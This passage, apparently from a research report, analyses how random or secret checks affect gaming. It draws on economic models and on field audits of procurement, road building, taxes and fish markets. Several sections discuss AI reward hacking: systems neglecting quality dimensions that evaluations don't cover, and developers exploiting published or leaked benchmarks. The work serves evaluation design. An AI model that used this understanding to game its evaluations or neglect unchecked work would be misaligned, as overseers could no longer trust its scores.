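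Ederer and colleagues also consider an employer who chooses between the two pay formulas after seeing the results. To save money, the employer will give the higher rate to whichever task went worse. If k = 0 and there is no noise, the worker's pay depends only on the worse task, and even a worker with r = 0 will do about 0.207 units of each task. The worker can't tell in advance which task will count, because that depends on how well they do each one, but nothing in the scheme is random.

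The argument changes slightly when the agent makes several attempts and only the best one counts. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers several equally likely reward functions, each giving 1 to a different action and 0 to all others. With two reward functions and two attempts, an agent that always chooses the same rewarded action has an expected score of 0.5, while one that picks randomly between the two rewarded actions on each attempt expects 0.75. The paper proves that, with two or more attempts, the best policy is to spread choices evenly over all the rewarded actions. The target is now a function of the agent's whole mixture of actions, but it is still fixed. If the best action under each reward function were a different trick, the agent would learn to spread its choices over the tricks.

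The average of ten criteria is often a better target than any one of them, and drawing one criterion at random each time sets that target with little checking. But for an agent that maximizes expected reward, the random draw deters gaming no more than scoring on the average would. Such an agent really complies only if doing so has the highest average score. For pass-or-fail checks, that depends on whether complying takes less effort than faking.

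### Randomness that works on risk-neutral agents

Random rules can still deter agents that don't mind risk, because the average of several rules may be harder to game than any of the rules alone. In Geary and Gouk's model, agents maximize their expected result under a published mixture of two classifiers. Suppose that being accepted is worth 2 more than being rejected, that faking the features either classifier rewards costs 1.5, and that satisfying both at once costs 2.5. Against one known classifier, the agent gains 2 by faking at a cost of 1.5, so it fakes. Against an even mixture, satisfying one classifier brings an expected gain of only 1 at a cost of 1.5, and satisfying both brings 2 at a cost of 2.5, so the agent does neither. The mixture would stop deterring the agent if satisfying both cost less than 2.

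In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg randomize the decision itself. In an example equivalent to one of theirs, half of a college's applicants have high test scores and deserve a place, and the other half have low scores and don't. A place is worth 1, and a low scorer can buy a high score for 0.5. If the college admits only high scorers, every low scorer buys a high score, so the college admits everyone and is right about half of them. If it instead admits everyone or no one regardless of score, it is also right about half.

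Suppose the college instead admits all the high scorers and, by lottery, half of the low scorers. Buying a high score now raises an applicant's chance of admission only from one half to certainty, which is worth no more than it costs, so nobody does it. The college makes the right decision for 75 per cent of applicants. The applicants know the odds exactly and respond to them as they would to a fixed rule. The lottery helps because it lets the college offer something between acceptance and rejection, which reduces the reward for faking.

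To keep applicants honest, the college has to admit half of the people it would rather turn away, and more of them as the cost of faking falls. If faking costs c, the best accuracy the college can reach in this example is (1 + c)/2, which is only 55 per cent at c = 0.1. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste on gaming. They prove more generally that, when there is a single measured feature and the cost of changing it meets certain conditions, at least one of the most efficient classifiers gives nobody a reason to change their features. They also show that the college could get the same 75 per cent accuracy with a noisier test, on which people who would otherwise score low got a high score half of the time. Neither approach makes anyone better qualified, but they think the noisier test would be easier to sustain, because a college running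 a lottery would be tempted to use information it had promised to ignore.

Randomizing the order of tests has a different effect, because the agent still has to pass all of them. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, consider an agent that must pass two tests and can change its features before each one. For example, a bank might buy liquid assets to pass a liquidity test, then sell them to improve its leverage ratio for the next. Suppose that passing both tests is worth 1, adjusting to each test in turn costs 0.6, and satisfying both at once costs 0.9. If the bank knows the order, it gains 0.4 by adjusting to each test in turn. If the order is secret and both orders are equally likely, that plan works only half the time and loses 0.1 on average, so the bank does better to satisfy both at once and gain 0.1.

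A secret random order therefore makes manipulation harder. But Qiu and Shan prove that when agents can only misrepresent themselves, a fixed order with stricter tests is at least as good, and sometimes better. Their overseer wants above all to avoid accepting anyone unqualified, and then to accept as many qualified agents as possible. Since agents can inflate their features under any order, the tests must be stricter than the real requirements. Some qualified agents can pass these stricter tests only by inflating their own features, and a known order makes that easier.

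The conclusion changes when agents can actually improve. An overseer then wants them to meet both requirements at once, and an agent who does so is qualified, so the tests don't need to be stricter than the real requirements. Under the paper's main cost assumptions, running the two tests in random order, with each order equally likely, accepts every agent who is or becomes qualified and nobody else, as long as the overseer doesn't reveal which test came first and the two requirements don't conflict too sharply. Running both tests at the same time gives the same result without those conditions.

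Xiao (2026), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, randomizes how much a rating reveals. A certifier rates a firm's product, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth given the rating. The firm is risk-neutral: it chooses its quality to maximize its expected price minus its costs. If the certifier always reveals quality, an extra unit of quality raises the price by 1. Suppose instead that every acceptable product gets a seal, but the certifier publishes a detailed assessment only some of the time, and products with only the seal are worth 10 on average. If it publishes assessments for half of the products of quality 6 and a fifth of those of quality 7, their average prices are 8 and 9.4, so the extra unit of quality raises the expected price by 1.4 instead of 1.

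Randomization cannot give every firm this extra incentive, because buyers on average pay exactly what the products are worth. If some products sell for more than they are worth, others must sell for less. Randomization strengthens the incentives of firms with low and high ability and weakens them for those in the middle, so it raises average quality only if firms of middling ability are scarce enough. Xiao proves that randomization has no value for many common distributions of ability, and that the best rating in those cases simply reveals quality above a minimum standard. In two of Xiao's examples where randomization does help, it raises average quality by 0.37 per cent and 10.69 per cent. Firms in this model cannot fake quality, so these gains come from greater effort.

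## How gaming moves to what is never checked

The random weights and ratings discussed so far applied to work the overseer could measure. Most jobs also include work that no check covers, and displacement occurs when gaming or neglect moves to that work.

### When tasks compete for effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both can happen at once, because incentive pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

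In most of their analysis, the burden of work depends only on the total attention the worker gives to all tasks. Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage willingly works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The school asks for 20 hours on basic skills and 20 on writing, and the teacher agrees. If the school then adds a small bonus for basic skills, every hour moved from writing to basic skills earns extra pay for no extra effort, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on basic skills. With a bigger bonus, the teacher might work 45 hours, but would still spend none of them on writing.

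If pupils need both, the school is better off paying the fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. More generally, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding any one of them. This holds even if the worker doesn't dislike risk.

This shift happens only when the tasks compete for the same worker's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for pay that depends less on results. An employer can also make it less attractive to neglect unmeasured tasks, without measuring more, by restricting what else workers may do with their time. They use this to explain why a firm might let a salesperson on commission do more personal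 business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

### What a random draw can't reach

The average score under a random draw, p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …, doesn't depend on work that none of the checks measures. If e is the agent's effort on such work, the expected reward for a little more of it is

p₁ ∂R₁/∂e + p₂ ∂R₂/∂e + … = 0

for any choice of odds. Dislike of risk doesn't help either, because work that never counts insures the agent against nothing.

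Random checks that secure compliance on the duties they cover can even worsen neglect of the duties they don't. For example, a nurse might have 40 hours a week for ten duties, each taking four hours to do well, or five with the records that inspectors want to see. Inspectors know how to check only eight of the ten. If they announce that they will check one particular duty, the nurse spends five hours on it and has 35 left, almost enough to do the other nine well. If they instead pick one of the eight at random and punish failure heavily, the nurse spends five hours on each of the eight and has no time left for the other two.

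Random checks help stop gaming from moving elsewhere when the overseer uses them to cover more duties. An inspectorate that can make only one check per visit could learn to check all ten duties and pick one of the ten at random, instead of one of eight. No duty would then be safe to neglect, provided the penalty was heavy enough to make up for the lower chance that each is checked.

### A version for AI systems

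Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. The quality of a system's output has N dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and security, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort, B, among all N, with diminishing returns on each. The developer gives dimension i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each covered dimension with a weight rᵢ. The system then behaves as if dimension i had the effective weight

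λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, or

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the system has almost fully adopted the developer's goals, and near 1 it responds almost entirely to the evaluation.

Wang and Huang prove that if every dimension gets some effort, each uncovered dimension gets less than the developer would ideally want. The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to the developer's own weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for uncovered dimensions and higher for all covered ones, since rᵢ is positive. If the system gave one uncovered dimension at least the ideal effort, it would also have to give the other uncovered dimensions at least the ideal, and all the covered ones more than the ideal because their ratio is higher. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

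For example, suppose there are four equally important dimensions, three of them covered. Quality on each is the square root of effort, and B = 4, so the ideal is one unit of effort on each. With λ = 0.5 and every w and r equal to 1, the system puts 1.23 units into each covered dimension and 0.31 into the uncovered one. Tripling the rewards to r = 3 cuts effort on the uncovered dimension to 0.08. Drawing one covered dimension at random for each evaluation changes nothing if the average rewards stay the same.

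The theorem shows that there is a loss but not that it is large. In the example with r = 1, total quality falls by only 3 per cent, because the extra effort on the covered dimensions makes up for most of the neglect. The loss would matter much more if the output were useless without the missing quality, as with a fast, readable program that leaks passwords.

The fixed budget limits the theorem more than any other assumption. If nobody evaluates the system, every effective weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ. These weights are proportional to the developer's own, so the system divides its effort ideally. In this model, it is therefore best not to evaluate the system unless the evaluation covers everything. This result depends on assuming that rewards don't change the system's total effort, although raising that effort is the main reason for having checks. If the system in the example would exert one unit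 of effort without evaluation and four with it, evaluation would raise effort on the uncovered dimension from 0.25 to 0.31, even though its share fell. Training can have a similar effect, since it changes what a model can do as well as how it divides its effort.

Another limit Wang and Huang acknowledge is that work on a covered dimension can improve an uncovered one. Careful reasoning, for instance, tends to make an answer more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this reduces the under-investment but removes it only if the overlap is perfect.

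### Whether checks fall behind as tools multiply

AI systems increasingly use tools such as search engines, code interpreters and email. Wang and Huang argue that the share of quality dimensions that evaluation covers must fall as the number of tools, T, grows. Each tool adds at least one dimension (whether the system uses it correctly), and some fraction α of all pairs of tools adds another (whether the system properly uses one tool's output in the other). There are therefore at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, so if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than T², the share covered tends to zero.

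Suppose every pair interacts, so that α = 1, and the developer can run ten checks per tool. Ten tools create 55 dimensions, all of which the developer can cover. A hundred tools create 5,050, of which the developer can cover 1,000, or about 20 per cent. With a thousand tools, coverage falls to 2 per cent.

This depends on α staying constant as tools are added. If each tool interacts with only about five others, however many tools there are in total, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to T and the same budget keeps up easily. Counting dimensions also treats them as equally important, but a developer may care far more about the few pairs of tools that could send private data to a stranger than about thousands of others.

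Losses also do not necessarily grow as coverage falls. Wang and Huang's theorem proves only that some distortion exists. It does not prove their conclusion that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit, which they base on the claim that distortion rises with the uncovered share. If the numerical example is extended to a large number of equally important dimensions, the loss peaks at about 6 per cent when the evaluation covers a third of them, and falls to about 1 per cent when it covers 2 per cent. At that point, so few dimensions are rewarded that they draw little effort away from the rest. At λ = 0.9 the loss is much larger, peaking at over 40 per cent, but it still shrinks as coverage approaches zero.

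A single overall score can depend on many things, although they also reject this approach because one number gives the system only one dimension of feedback. In their own model, the system would divide its effort ideally if its score equaled the developer's weighted sum of all N dimensions. In practice, it is hard to find a judge whose score responds to everything that matters.

A developer who can design tests after making a random draw can partly avoid the cost of covering every pair. With a hundred tools there are 4,950 pairs. Drawing 50 and writing tests only for those would give each pair about a 1 per cent chance of being tested. To deter neglect, however, the penalty for a failure would then have to be about a hundred times what the system gains by neglecting a pair. Drawing from tests that already exist saves only the cost of running them, whereas Wang and Huang's argument concerns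 the cost of building and maintaining them.

### Audits in Chile, Indonesia and Ecuador

Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through open auctions or directly from a supplier they choose. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audits led these bodies to use auctions less, even though the government was encouraging auctions and the national audit agency expected its audits to help. In 2011 and 2012 the agency used a secret score to help decide which bodies to audit, so the researchers could compare similar bodies just above and just below the score's cutoffs. Above the cutoffs, the share of bodies audited was 16 to 19 percentage points higher, and the share of spending that went through auctions was 6.9 to 8.9 points lower. The share that went through direct contracts was higher by about as much. Over half of the shift relied on claims of an emergency,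 the justification that officials most often overuse.

This seems to have happened because auctions gave auditors more to check. At the researchers' request, the agency recorded every check in a further set of audits, covering 105 contracts. Auditors made about 51 checks and found roughly 4.5 infractions per auction, compared with about 19 checks and 1.8 infractions per direct contract. Auctions were also twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation. The gap in the number of checks hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the size and type of purchase. Audited officials could learn that auctions, the procedure the government preferred, were more likely to get them into trouble.

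Because of the change, contracts went more often to small, local and existing suppliers, and prices rose by 10 to 15 per cent in the small group of products where the researchers could measure them and where buying had shifted most. The researchers could not reliably estimate how much a single audit changed, because the cutoffs moved the audit rate too little. The effect also halved in the second year, perhaps because bodies below the cutoffs learned the same lesson.

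The agency chose bodies by score and judgement, told them at the start of the year, and worked through a standard checklist, so these checks were not random. Gaming moved to a procedure the agency checked less, not one it never checked. Random selection could help here. Gerardino and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that auditors examine only a random sample of the steps in each auction, so that both procedures face the same number of checks. But auditors would then miss some infractions in auctions. They could instead look harder at the reasons officials give for avoiding auctions.

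In Indonesia, audits reduced theft, but officials also hired more of their relatives. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with government money. A random selection learned before construction that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4 per cent. To measure theft, separate teams of engineers dug ten samples from each road, priced the materials, asked workers about their wages, and compared the total with what the village said it had spent. Missing spending on the roads was 27.7 per cent in the control villages and 19.2 per cent in the audited ones. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the method and the items included, and Olken settled on about eight.

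The auditors didn't check who was hired. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30 per cent. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well, but Olken thinks favouritism is more likely. People with many other social ties, whom officials might also have trusted, were not significantly more likely to be hired in audited villages.

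Olken chose at random which villages to audit, but told those villages in advance that the audit was certain, so calling the audits "random" is misleading. If anything, the control villages faced the random check, with a 4 per cent chance of an audit, and they stole more. That chance was a weak deterrent where criminal prosecution was rare. Even in the villages certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures that didn't prove theft.

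Firms that raised their reported revenue after a tax campaign in Ecuador offset nearly all of the increase by reporting higher costs. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than it had calculated using information from their customers, banks and customs records. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that only 10 to 20 per cent of the firms filed a corrected return. These firms declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit barely rose. Most often they added the costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not easily verify. The notices concerned years that had already ended, so the firms were changing only what they reported.

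The notices also show how much a precise target helps the agent. When the notice stated the authority's own revenue figure, 36 per cent of the firms that filed a correction matched it exactly, and firms that raised their revenue did so by 93 cents per dollar of the discrepancy. When it mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount, they added only 36 cents per dollar. The authority selected these firms partly for the size of their discrepancies, so this was a targeted check, and every firm knew that it concerned revenue. A secret random choice between revenue and costs might have worked better, but only if the authority had been able to verify costs. (An experiment in Chilean fish markets, which the next section describes, did vary how predictable inspections were.)

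### Random audits and outcome checks in simulation

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) compares ways of limiting displacement in simulated markets of 80 firms. The firms learn by trial and error which of seven strategies pays best, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Making the rules precise enough for a computer to apply raised the share of firms just inside the legal limit from 37 to 41 per cent and an index of harm to consumers from 0.175 to 0.202.

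An "anti-gaming" design brought both figures most of the way back down without increasing the expected number of audits. It adjusted the rules over time, partly randomized where audits fell, and triggered a review when signs of actual harm appeared. Removing the random element raised the share of firms near the limit only from 38.3 to 38.9 per cent, and the harm index only from 0.177 to 0.179. Removing the check on harm raised the index to 0.197, so almost all of the consumer protection came from that check. Even with the full design, the share of firms choosing a loophole strategy rose slightly, from 11.4 to 12.6 per cent.

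This comparison favours the outcome check to some extent, because the check used a noisy and partly delayed signal of the same harm the simulation measured. Real regulators often lack such a direct signal. The firms' costs and the harm they cause were also chosen for the simulation, not estimated from a real industry.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that must report a fairness measure for its AI system in each of twelve rounds. An auditor verifies some of the reports and allows for sampling error. When the true figure is about 50 per cent, the auditor flags errors above 3.1 percentage points if the company reports on 1,000 people, but only errors above 9.8 points if it reports on 100.

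A company that wants to overstate its figure by 5 points can do so in two ways. If the auditor skips some rounds and the company knows which, it can overstate in those and be honest in the rest. If the auditor checks every round, the company can cut its sample to 100 people and overstate every time. Burnat and Davidson call this a trade-off between coverage and granularity, since auditing more rounds doesn't make the samples any larger.

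Cutting the sample also hides harm by shifting it to people left out of the reports. The benchmark calculates harm by multiplying the size of each misstatement by the number of people it concerns. With full samples and an audit every third round, the harm in unaudited reports came to 400, and nobody was left out. When the company cut its samples, the harm in those reports fell to 39, but the harm to people left out rose to 534.

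A rule requiring a sample of at least 500 caught the small samples at the first audit. Another rule, which required audits every round after one suspicious gap, caught a company that always overstated, but no rule caught both kinds of gaming. A company that knew the planned audit dates and was honest only on those dates escaped every rule.

One of the auditing policies picks its rounds at random, but the company knows the dates from the start, so the policy doesn't test random checking as the term is used here. Burnat and Davidson expect that a secret draw would weaken the company's evasion, and arithmetic supports them. If the auditor secretly draws four of the twelve rounds, a company that overstates in one round escapes two times in three. One that overstates in three rounds escapes about one time in four, and one that does so in nine or more never escapes. But small samples would still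 hide the error in whichever round the auditor picks. Adding the minimum sample of 500 would solve that problem in this example, because the auditor would then flag any error above about 4.4 points. However, the minimum also penalizes honest companies with few users.

### How to tell whether checks do net good

Checks can still be useful when they displace gaming, because the agent may not recover everything it gave up. In the Indonesian villages, the extra jobs for relatives came to roughly a tenth of all jobs on the roads, if the households surveyed were typical. Unskilled wages were about a fifth of road spending, so even if the wages for the extra jobs were pure favours, they would amount to only about 2 per cent of spending. Missing money fell by about 8 percentage points. Olken estimates that the audits produced a net benefit of $245 per village, after subtracting the auditors' costs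 and the officials' lost gains from theft. The estimate leaves out favouritism in hiring, but it would take a good deal of favouritism to cancel the benefit.

Checking part of a job can also leave the rest roughly as it was. In a separate arm of the same experiment, hundreds of villagers received invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, while missing materials, which make up most of a road's cost, didn't change significantly. The officials don't seem to have stolen more materials to compensate, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

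A check's result can't show how much displacement occurred. If Ecuador's tax authority had looked only at the revenue firms declared, it would have thought its notices very effective. The overseer needs to measure an outcome that doesn't affect the agent's reward, and compare it with the same outcome for similar agents who faced fewer checks. Olken's engineers did this. Villagers didn't hear about the engineering survey until the surveyors arrived, and the government auditors never received its results.

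If the checked measure and the unrewarded outcome both improve, the agent is probably doing more real work. If the unrewarded outcome stays the same, the improvement may be fake, or limited to the part that was checked. If it gets worse, effort or gaming has probably moved elsewhere. Measuring one unrewarded outcome may not be enough. The road samples couldn't show who was getting the jobs, and Olken found out only by surveying households as well. A firm that can't hide revenue can still invent costs, and an official who can't steal cement can still give jobs to relatives, so it helps to ask how else the agent could get the same benefit and to measure that too.

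For AI systems, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation ignores. Private test sets can serve a similar purpose, as long as nobody's reward depends on the score. Once an overseer rewards or punishes agents for an outcome, that outcome becomes another check, and the overseer needs to measure a different one to find out where gaming has moved.

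## What agents believe about hidden checks, and what they learn

An agent that knows every possible check has no reason to work on anything those checks don't cover, even if they are chosen at random. But if it doesn't know the full list, it may overestimate what can be checked, and so work on things that nobody can check. Secrecy can therefore motivate work that randomness alone cannot, but only through the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong from the start and which change as the agent sees more checks.

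Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, study this problem for organisations that test language models. The evaluator wants models that are good at everything society needs, but has tests for only part of it. Developers often have private tests, so they may know about weaknesses that the evaluator can't measure. The paper analyses how the evaluator can get developers to use that knowledge.

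### Working for tests that don't exist

In the paper's evaluation game, the evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer then chooses a model. Finally, the evaluator picks the tasks and publishes the score, which is all the developer cares about. The evaluator cares about the model's average performance across all the tasks that matter, weighted by importance.

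Suppose four abilities matter equally: mathematics, coding, medical advice in Swahili, and a fourth that neither side has thought of. The developer has 4 units of effort, and performance on each ability is the square root of the effort put into it. Putting 1 unit into each would give an average performance of 1, the best possible. The evaluator has tests only for mathematics and coding. If it publishes them, the developer puts 2 units into each and nothing into the other two abilities, and average performance across all four is 0.71.

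Truong and colleagues prove that any published fixed set of tasks can fail in this way if it leaves anything out, because some possible missing task matters enough to make the developer's choice the wrong one. This is a worst-case result, so a published test may still lose little if the missing tasks need much the same skills as the published ones.

Their alternative, the single-sample mechanism, scores the model on one task drawn at random from a list that the evaluator keeps secret. Let fᵢ(θ) be the performance of model θ on task i, and let qᵢ be the probability the developer assigns to that task being the one drawn. The developer then chooses the model with the highest value of

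q₁f₁(θ) + q₂f₂(θ) + …

This is the same kind of fixed average that a risk-neutral agent maximizes under any random scoring rule, except that it uses the developer's beliefs instead of the true odds.

In the example, the developer has its own test of medical advice in Swahili and wrongly assumes that the evaluator has one too. If it thinks each of the three abilities it knows about is equally likely to be tested, it puts 1.33 units into each, including medical advice, and average performance rises from 0.71 to 0.87.

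The improvement comes from keeping the tests secret, although Truong and colleagues describe the method as randomized evaluation. If the evaluator published its list of two tests and drew one at random, the developer would again put 2 units into each and ignore everything else. Drawing at random only reduces how much testing the evaluator has to do, as it does with any agent that maximizes its expected score.

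Secrecy helps here because the developer overestimates the evaluator, but it can also do harm. If the evaluator did have a test of medical advice in Swahili and the developer had never considered the subject, the developer would work on it only if the test were published. Likewise, a developer that thinks the evaluator has only the standard tests will prepare only for those. The fourth ability gets no effort under either policy, because a developer cannot prepare for a test it has never imagined.

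The model also leaves out faking. A developer can raise its score only by improving its own model's true ability on the tasks it expects to be tested on, not by doing well on particular questions that may have leaked. In this report's terms, the faking cost F(S) is infinite, and the only danger is neglect. The results therefore support secrecy as a way to broaden real work, but they don't show whether secrecy would stop a developer that had found an easy way to score well on many tests at once.

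### How much wrong beliefs can cost

The evaluator's loss depends on how far the developer's beliefs differ from what society needs. Let μᵢ be the importance of task i, with all the μs adding up to 1. Let B be the largest difference in performance between any two models on any task. Then the loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

B × (|μ₁ − q₁| + |μ₂ − q₂| + …).

To see why, compare the best model for society with the one the developer chooses. The loss is the difference between them on each task, weighted by μ. The developer's model does at least as well when the weights are q, so using μ − q as the weights instead of μ can only make the total larger or leave it the same. No difference on a single task exceeds B, which gives the limit. (The paper states a limit twice as large, but its assumptions support this tighter one. The loss can also never exceed B.)

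If the developer's beliefs match society's needs exactly, the limit is zero, and the developer chooses the best model for society even though the evaluator can test only part of what matters. Otherwise the limit can be too loose to help much. In the example, the limit is a loss of 1, the entire value the best model achieves, while the actual loss is 0.13.

The condition for a small loss is hard to meet because the developer must both know what society needs and believe that the evaluator is testing for those needs in roughly the right proportions. Truong and colleagues think that leading developers are often well informed about new capabilities, but they acknowledge that developers' beliefs about an evaluator are hard to measure.

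### What repeated draws give away

Most evaluators test models repeatedly, and developers learn something about the list from each published result. Suppose that in the example the evaluator reveals the task it drew after every round, and that the developer starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen each of the three tasks once. After ten rounds with five draws of mathematics and five of coding, the developer puts the chance of a medical question at 1 in 13 instead of 1 in 3. It cuts its effort on medical advice from 1.33 units to about 0.05, and average performance falls from 0.87 to 0.76. With more rounds, performance would fall back towards 0.71, the result under a published list.

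The evaluator could reveal less by drawing fewer tasks each time, but its scores would be noisier. If it averages the results of k tasks from a long list, the variance of the score is roughly proportional to 1/k. Drawing ten tasks instead of one therefore gives a much steadier ranking but reveals ten times as many tasks.

Truong and colleagues derive a limit on the loss from this kind of learning. They assume that the developer knows every task and starts with beliefs that match society's needs. If those beliefs carry as much weight as one observation for each of N tasks, then after t rounds of k draws each, the developer's new beliefs give its observations a weight of kt/(kt + N) and its original beliefs the rest. The loss is at most 2B times the weight on the observations. With 400 tasks, drawing one per round for 40 rounds gives the observations a weight of 9 per cent. Drawing ten per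 round gives them 50 per cent, at which point the limit equals B and no longer constrains the loss.

The loss need not rise when the limit does. If the evaluator's draws matched society's needs, a developer that learned the true odds would work on those needs. Leaks do lasting damage only when they reveal a bias or gap in the tests.

The paper's remedy is therefore to keep correcting the tests. In each round, the evaluator discovers one task it has tested too little, and the largest gaps are the most likely to be found. It then moves a fraction ρ of its testing towards that task and similar ones. Truong and colleagues suggest that users' complaints could reveal the gaps, since people are more likely to report serious failures. By the time a developer has learned the odds of each task being tested, those odds have moved closer to what society needs.

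The paper's limit on the loss under this remedy has two parts. One shrinks by a fraction ρ each round, so at ρ = 0.1 it halves in about seven rounds. The other doesn't shrink, because each correction concentrates on the area around one gap instead of matching society's needs as a whole. Correction therefore brings the developer's incentives close to what society needs, but generally not all the way. It also can't fix a failure that nobody notices or reports.

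Real evaluators may correct their tests slowly. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, added about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. They argue that many benchmarks publish every task and rarely change the list, which combines the two worst choices in the paper's model.

### A simulation built on real test results

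To see how large these effects might be, Truong and colleagues built a simulation from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark for language models. They took the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions and fitted a statistical model that describes each question by how much it draws on eight underlying skills. From these questions they made a pool of 400 tasks. Four of the skills were hidden from the simulated evaluator, which could test only the 90 tasks that needed none of them. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

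When the evaluator published its tests, the developer worked on the four skills they covered, and publishing more tests of the same skills didn't help. Under the secret draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own to train on came close to the best possible result. Developers that knew about fewer skills did worse.

The researchers then simulated 200 rounds of testing. Without correction, the loss grew over time, and faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. When the evaluator corrected 10 or 20 per cent of its testing each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. But the losses were small throughout. In the runs that the paper plots round by round, they stayed at around 0.006 or less, compared with a few tenths for the models' overall usefulness.

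The paper also gives a formula for how many tasks to draw each round, which balances noise against leaks. For correction rates of 1 and 10 per cent, the formula gives about 10 and 12 tasks, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. Truong and colleagues still consider the formula a usable guide, partly because a wide range of choices did almost equally well at the higher rate.

The simulation took only the relationships between skills and questions from real data. It derived the developer's behaviour from the theory, so it can't show whether real developers would prepare for tests that might not exist. Two field experiments with inspectors and police provide better evidence on how people learn about hidden checks.

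### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report an experiment on how to enforce the ban. Most hake reaches consumers through outdoor markets. The vendors move between neighbourhoods in groups, called circuits, and typically set up in each place on the same two days every week. The study covered 106 circuits, which served 280 markets.

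In September 2015 the national fisheries service sent inspectors to 83 circuits chosen at random. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. In 39 of the circuits the inspectors kept to a regular weekly schedule, and in the other 44 the researchers varied the days at random without changing the number of visits. Separately, the researchers assigned 49 of the circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two. They also randomized a publicity campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake during the ban, so some circuits had only inspections, some only publicity, some both and some neither.

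The inspectors' records would not have shown whatever the vendors hid, so the researchers sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake. The shoppers were mostly women in their forties who looked like ordinary customers, and they didn't know which markets had inspections. They made about 900 visits to stalls and asked for hake even when none was on display.

In markets with inspections but no publicity, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more than in the control markets. But the share selling hake in any form fell by only 13.0 points more, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some vendors had moved their hake to coolers behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had caught or bought it in August, before the ban. The ban also covered frozen hake, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors assured the shoppers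 that the "frozen" fish was really fresh, and stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to sell it.

The two estimates are too imprecise to show how much of the fall in open sales came from stalls hiding their hake, but the shoppers recorded the hiding directly. In circuits with inspections, 7.2 per cent of stalls sold "frozen" hake and 3.2 per cent sold hidden hake. Shoppers found neither practice in markets that had only the publicity campaign or in control markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected circuit.

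The design of the inspections made a large difference to total sales, including hidden and "frozen" fish:

| Policy | Extra fall in stalls selling any hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | $4.51 |
| Inspections twice a week | 7.0 | $17.79 |
| Inspections once a week | 16.2 | $4.13 |
| Publicity campaign only | 13.1 | $4.98 |

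The difference between unpredictable and predictable schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Unpredictable inspections cost about 10 per cent more to run, because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but they saved about three times as many fish. The difference between weekly and twice-weekly inspections was not significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment doesn't establish that more frequent inspections backfire. The costs per fish saved are calculated from the same estimates and are just as uncertain.

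### Why more visits can teach evasion

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak used a model to explain why frequent inspections might do worse. In the model, a vendor learns from every visit that inspections are more common than expected, which makes selling hake less attractive. But the vendor also learns where inspectors tend to look and where they don't, which makes selling hake safer.

Each day a risk-neutral vendor can sell openly, sell defensively by hiding or "freezing" the fish, or not sell hake at all. Let v be the value of a day's hake sales, Ω the fine, c the cost of the defensive measures, and θ̂ the chance of a visit as the vendor sees it. After Y visits, the defensive measures get the vendor through an inspection with probability g(Y), which rises with Y but never reaches 1. The vendor compares

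- selling openly, worth v − Ωθ̂;
- selling defensively, worth v − Ωθ̂(1 − g(Y)) − c;
- not selling, worth 0.

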